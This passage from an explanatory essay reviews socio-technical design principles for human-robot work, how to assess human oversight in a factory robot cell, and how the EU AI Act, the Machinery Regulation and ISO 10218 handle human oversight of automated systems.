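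McKay and her co-authors also distinguish three ways of allocating tasks. Designers can give each task to the person or machine that does it better, automate everything they can and leave the rest to people, or let tasks move between people and machines as conditions change. Bainbridge criticised the second approach. The third requires more training, since people have to stay able to do work the machine normally does.

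McKay and colleagues illustrate the principles by comparing two designs for an invented pizza restaurant. In one, specialised teams take orders and cook fresh food. In the other, customers order on tablets and a few staff with interchangeable roles reheat food from a central kitchen. The second design works better when a staff member is ill, but only the first has the ingredients to switch to pasta and salads if the pizza oven fails.

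The comparison reveals risks that a list of equipment would miss, but it cannot show that the principles improve results, because the restaurant is invented. The chapter's predictions also conflict. Its table of benefits lists serving more customers more efficiently as an advantage of the tablet design, while the hypothesis for its proposed computer simulation is that the specialised teams would do better on a busy day. The chapter describes how to run that simulation but reports no results.

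*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) describes socio-technical methods for workplace safety, presents six case studies and rates how well the methods address theoretical and practical questions. These ratings can help an assessor choose a method, but they do not measure whether workplaces that used it had fewer accidents. The best evidence that work organisation affects results still comes from studies of coal faces, car plants and steel lines, none of which tested Clegg's list.

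### Proposals for human-robot teams

Clegg wrote about technology that stayed much the same once installed, while people adapted to it. According to Ang, Sankaran and Liu, in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory*, published in 2025, robots that learn break this assumption because both sides keep changing. The three researchers, from the University of Technology Sydney, kept 26 existing principles and added eight:

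- adaptive autonomy
- agility and responsiveness
- management of mental workload
- ethics
- transparency and explainability
- joint sense-making
- trustworthiness
- management of unpredictability

An assessor would have to treat the result of an acceptance test as temporary. Suppose workers know that a robot tends to drop tall boxes, so they stand nearby when tall boxes come through. If a software update fixes that fault but makes the robot squeeze soft boxes, the workers will be watching the wrong boxes. Measuring interventions again after each update and telling workers what has changed would address this problem.

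The researchers chose the principles by reviewing earlier lists and discussing them after three years of observing design work. This method can show which principles three experienced people consider relevant, but not whether a team builds a better robot with 34 principles than with 19 or none.

*Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges* (Davis, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) uses the Australian screw-driving robot described earlier as a practical case. Its developers were used to building fully autonomous robots. This one could find each screw's position in the building's digital plans but could not move safely around a building site alone, so they designed it to work with people and brought in socio-technical researchers. The engineers and researchers first had to agree on what words such as "autonomy" and "joint optimisation" meant. Davis and his colleagues conclude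 that socio-technical specialists should act as facilitators who help others find a solution.

They report that the resulting human-robot team installed 300-millimetre screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers. No second team developed the same robot without socio-technical advice, so the gain may have come from the engineering. The project also left out construction workers, although involving users is one of the approach's main principles. Two of the three Sydney researchers are among the co-authors, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

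UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration* describes another Australian proposal, for "co-evolving" systems. Its most useful example is software that predicts where crime will occur. Police patrols reduced crime in the predicted places, the software then classed those places as no longer at risk, the patrols left and crime returned. The same could happen in a factory if operators prevented faults by hand and the maintenance software recommended fewer inspections because few faults were recorded. The article also attributes an 80% failure rate of IBM's Watson in healthcare to a misunderstanding of how people and machines work together. It cites no source for the figure, and bad medical advice would explain failure just as well.

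### Keeping the organisation in the loop

A "human in the loop" is a person who can check or correct an automated system while it works. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that this person can do little without the organisation's support, and that companies should also keep "the organization in the loop". Workers need time to examine a warning, colleagues who know things they don't, and supervisors who back them when they overrule the software.

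He developed the idea from predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor data to warn of faults before they happen. In the chassis division of a German carmaker, with about 1,500 staff, early tests produced many false warnings, and an operator had to inspect the equipment after each one. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, partly because they feared operators would change the warning thresholds to save themselves work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Both concerns were reasonable, and a trial change that a team reviews before making it permanent would address them.

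At a pump manufacturer, technicians and data analysts jointly examine unusual readings flagged by a machine-learning system. If they understand the cause, they write a rule for simpler software, which can then show the reason for its next warning. They do this extra work the first time so that later faults are easier to understand.

An assessor can test such arrangements by following one false alarm from the machine to whoever can change the software. The assessor can ask how long the operator had to check the alarm, and whether anyone recorded why the operator dismissed it so that the service team could follow the decision. If the same false alarm sounded again a month later, the organisation had not learned from the first one.

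Herrmann bases his account on interviews and group discussions, including four in-depth interviews at the carmaker that identified 77 challenges. This is good evidence of what can go wrong, but he does not compare downtime or false alarms before and after a company adopted the practices. He also judges the options by how well they preserve people's autonomy and use their experience, so his preference for involving operators is not evidence that involving them keeps more pumps running.

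### An assessment sheet for a palletising cell

None of these methods gives a buyer a standard set of figures. The hypothetical sheet below gives such a set for a robot cell that must stack 4,800 boxes in an eight-hour shift. At 5 seconds a box, stacking takes 400 minutes, which leaves 80 minutes for stops.

| Entry | Finding | How it could change the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 99.5% of boxes placed correctly at the first attempt, or 24 failures per shift | A rival with 99.8% success that cannot correct its own errors would need a person just as often |
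| Interventions per 1,000 cycles | 2.1, or 10 per shift; the cell corrects the other 14 failures itself | At 5.2, even the day shift would miss its target |
| Minutes and skill per intervention | A line worker clears nine in 2 minutes each; the tenth takes a technician 15 minutes | A design that let line workers clear the tenth could be worth a higher price |
| Repair time | 6 hours per breakdown, 4 of them waiting for a part | The buyer could require the seller to keep a spare part on site |
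| Staffing on the worst shift | At night, one line worker, with a technician an hour away | The cell misses its night target |
| Authority to stop the line | The worker must first phone a supervisor, which takes 5 minutes | Another 60 boxes arrive; the factory should change the rule or pay for a longer buffer |
| Training needed to keep skills | A difficult fault occurs twice a year across four crews, so each crew sees it every two years | Two hours' practice a quarter for eight people adds 64 hours a year to the cost |
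| Who answers for errors | The shift manager, who cannot change the seller's settings | The buyer should obtain access to the settings or make the seller liable for them |

The staffing entry matters most here. The cell would have passed a trial on the day shift, when the nine simple faults take 18 minutes and the technician's fault takes 15, for a total of 33 of the 80 minutes available. At night, the technician's journey raises the total to 93 minutes, and the cell falls about 150 boxes short.

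The factory could solve this without a better robot by training the night worker to clear the difficult fault. The total would then be 48 minutes, even if that worker took twice as long as the technician. If the law or the seller's warranty allowed only a technician to open that part of the cell, the factory would need a night technician or another cell. As with the two press-loading robots, the factory could not learn any of this from the success rate alone.

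A short trial gives only rough figures. Ten interventions in one shift are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 4 per 1,000 cycles (a 95% interval, if the interventions are independent). After ten shifts and 100 interventions, the range narrows to about 1.7 to 2.5. But those shifts would include only about ten faults that need a technician, the most expensive kind, so the true rate of these faults could still be anywhere from half to nearly double the measured rate. The uncertainty is greater if faults come in bursts.

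The trial should use the factory's own boxes, include a change of product and run on the worst shift. Someone other than the seller should keep the record. It should contain the same details as the records of the robot trials discussed earlier, including preventive adjustments and the hours worked by the seller's engineers.

### Criticisms of the approach

Critics find the principles too vague to guide a purchase. Walker (2008) warns in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* that the precise meaning of "sociotechnical" is often unclear and that the term risks becoming a buzzword. The lists have also multiplied and grown longer. *A Synthesis of Sociotechnical Principles for System Design* (2020) names eight earlier sets of authors, and the lists have grown from Cherns's nine principles to Clegg's 19 and Sydney's 34. Researchers have dropped some principles as irrelevant to a new setting,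 but they rarely test whether following a principle improves anything. Defenders can reply that a principle is meant to prompt a question, as the six in the table above do, but answering that question still requires a measurement.

The approach can also be slow. *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2026) cites research showing that human-oriented work design pays off only in the long run, while its early costs and risks are hard to quantify. This deters small companies in particular. An assessor can shorten the work by matching it to the decision. A buyer would run an acceptance trial for a palletising cell anyway, so filling in the sheet mostly adds the time spent counting and asking questions. Redesigning jobs across a whole plant takes much longer, and a quick decision may bring a real saving.

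A harder problem is that advocates can explain any outcome. They can say that an automated plant failed because it neglected its workers, or succeeded because it organised them well. McKay and colleagues' conflicting predictions for the busy restaurant show how easily this happens. The remedy is to write down a prediction before installation. The prediction on the sheet is that the cell will miss its night target with a technician an hour away. If the cell meets the target for three months without extra help, the assessment was wrong.

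Unions, managers or assessors could also use the approach to defend existing jobs. Herrmann defines human-centred AI partly as an approach that maintains the relevance of human contributions as automation increases. Adopting that goal means deciding in advance that people should stay. This is a legitimate value, but it should be stated separately from any claim that the machine performs better with them. A fair assessment can recommend removing people, and should do so if a checker spoils good pallets more often than they catch bad ones. The method has not always protected jobs, since the reorganised coal face in Durham made a shift official unnecessary.

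Hirsch-Kreinsen mainly objects that the approach treats the company as a closed "container" and gives too little weight to suppliers, customers, labour law and differences between industries, all of which limit what a factory can redesign. He also questions whether all workers want the richer jobs advocates offer. In his research, low-skilled logistics workers often preferred predictable routine because it was less stressful, and employees have rejected experiments with group work. An assessor therefore has to ask the people concerned what they want. The assessment can also cover suppliers and contractors, but this makes it slower, which is already a criticism of the approach.

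### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

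These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of listed uses, including software that allocates work based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigns technicians to stopped machines based on the technicians' past results could fall into this group even if the machines do not. The second group covers AI in products that already have safety rules. In the 2024 text, such AI is high-risk if the product must be assessed by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

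The EU postponed both sets of duties in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Industry groups had also pressed for machinery to fall under the machinery rules alone, so a manufacturer needs to check the amended Act to see whether Article 14 applies to it directly or the machinery rules apply instead.

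The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines with or without AI, and requires features such as emergency stops and a way to disconnect the machine from its energy sources. Where a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body must assess it. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation defines supervision as remote monitoring that need not be continuous.

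ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The first covers the robot, and the second covers the complete cell, including the tool, the guards and the tasks people do there. The 2025 revision makes the requirements for safety-related controls more explicit, adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous if it holds a knife. For safety, at least, the standard makes engineers assess the robot together with its surroundings.

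| Rule | Who must act | Oversight it provides for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | A design that people can understand, override and stop | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation using the system | Competent overseers with authority and support | As above |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Safe controls, stops and maintenance access | 20 January 2027 |
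| ISO 10218:2025 | Robot makers and cell builders | Safe operation, programming and repair | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

Complying with a standard can support a manufacturer's claim to meet the law. In the EU, it gives a formal presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal under the relevant regulation, and only for the requirements the standard covers.

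In the palletising cell, if a learning camera only finds boxes and a separate light beam stops the robot when someone enters, the camera would normally fall outside the high-risk category, and the machinery rules would cover the cell. If a self-learning camera also detects people and controls when the robot slows down, it performs a safety function and needs outside assessment. A manufacturer selling this second cell in 2027 would have to meet the machinery rules about 18 months before the AI Act's duties for products begin.

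Much of the human work around factory robots therefore lies outside Article 14. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it does not require a factory to have enough people to clear jams or meet its output target. None of these rules limits how many machines one technician may look after.

### Oversight on paper and in practice

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, which is easier to verify than whether they do so in practice. An inspector can confirm that the stop button works, that the manual explains the robot's limits and that the overseer has attended a course. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, and it does not expressly require comparing results with and without that person. The Siemens inspectors who saw only a quality score could overrule the AI, but they made the result worse.

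A factory could test its oversight by sending 20 badly stacked pallets past the worker who checks them, at irregular intervals over a month and without warning, and also counting how many good pallets the worker stops. If the worker catches 18 of the bad ones, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%. The factory should then compare the total errors with those of the cell alone and those of a simple sensor that measures whether a pallet leans. A worker who catches 90% may still be unnecessary if the sensor catches 95% and raises few false alarms.

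Ben Green of the University of Michigan considers the gap between permitted and effective oversight a reason to rethink such laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and sellers shift responsibility to whoever operates it. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green applies the idea to the decision to adopt the technology.

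Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification before the agency adopted the algorithm. The nearest equivalent for a private factory would be to make the buyer prove that the night worker can do what the safety plan assumes, and to let workers' representatives examine the proof.

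His criticism is strongest where a person checks predictions about other people, as in decisions about welfare or bail, because the right answer may never be known. A jammed palletiser is easier to oversee because the worker can see the jam and nobody has to judge the robot's reasoning. Stopping a machine that is about to hit someone takes less expertise than checking its calculations, but somebody has to be watching or a sensor has to react in time.

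There is also a good case for keeping a legal minimum. Without one, a seller could leave out the override or hide information an operator needs, and training could not make up for that. The Siemens result supports a duty on designers as much as it counts against relying on inspectors, since the heatmaps alone made the difference. Abolishing the duty would not produce the evidence Green asks for either, because sellers who no longer had to design for oversight would have one less reason to test it.

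The duty would be easier to enforce if it stated what the human overseer is there to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles, including correcting errors, slowing a process down, taking responsibility and preserving a job. Each role needs a different test. Planted faults can show whether a worker corrects errors, but a manager who answers for the pallets needs the power to halt deliveries, which that test would not check.
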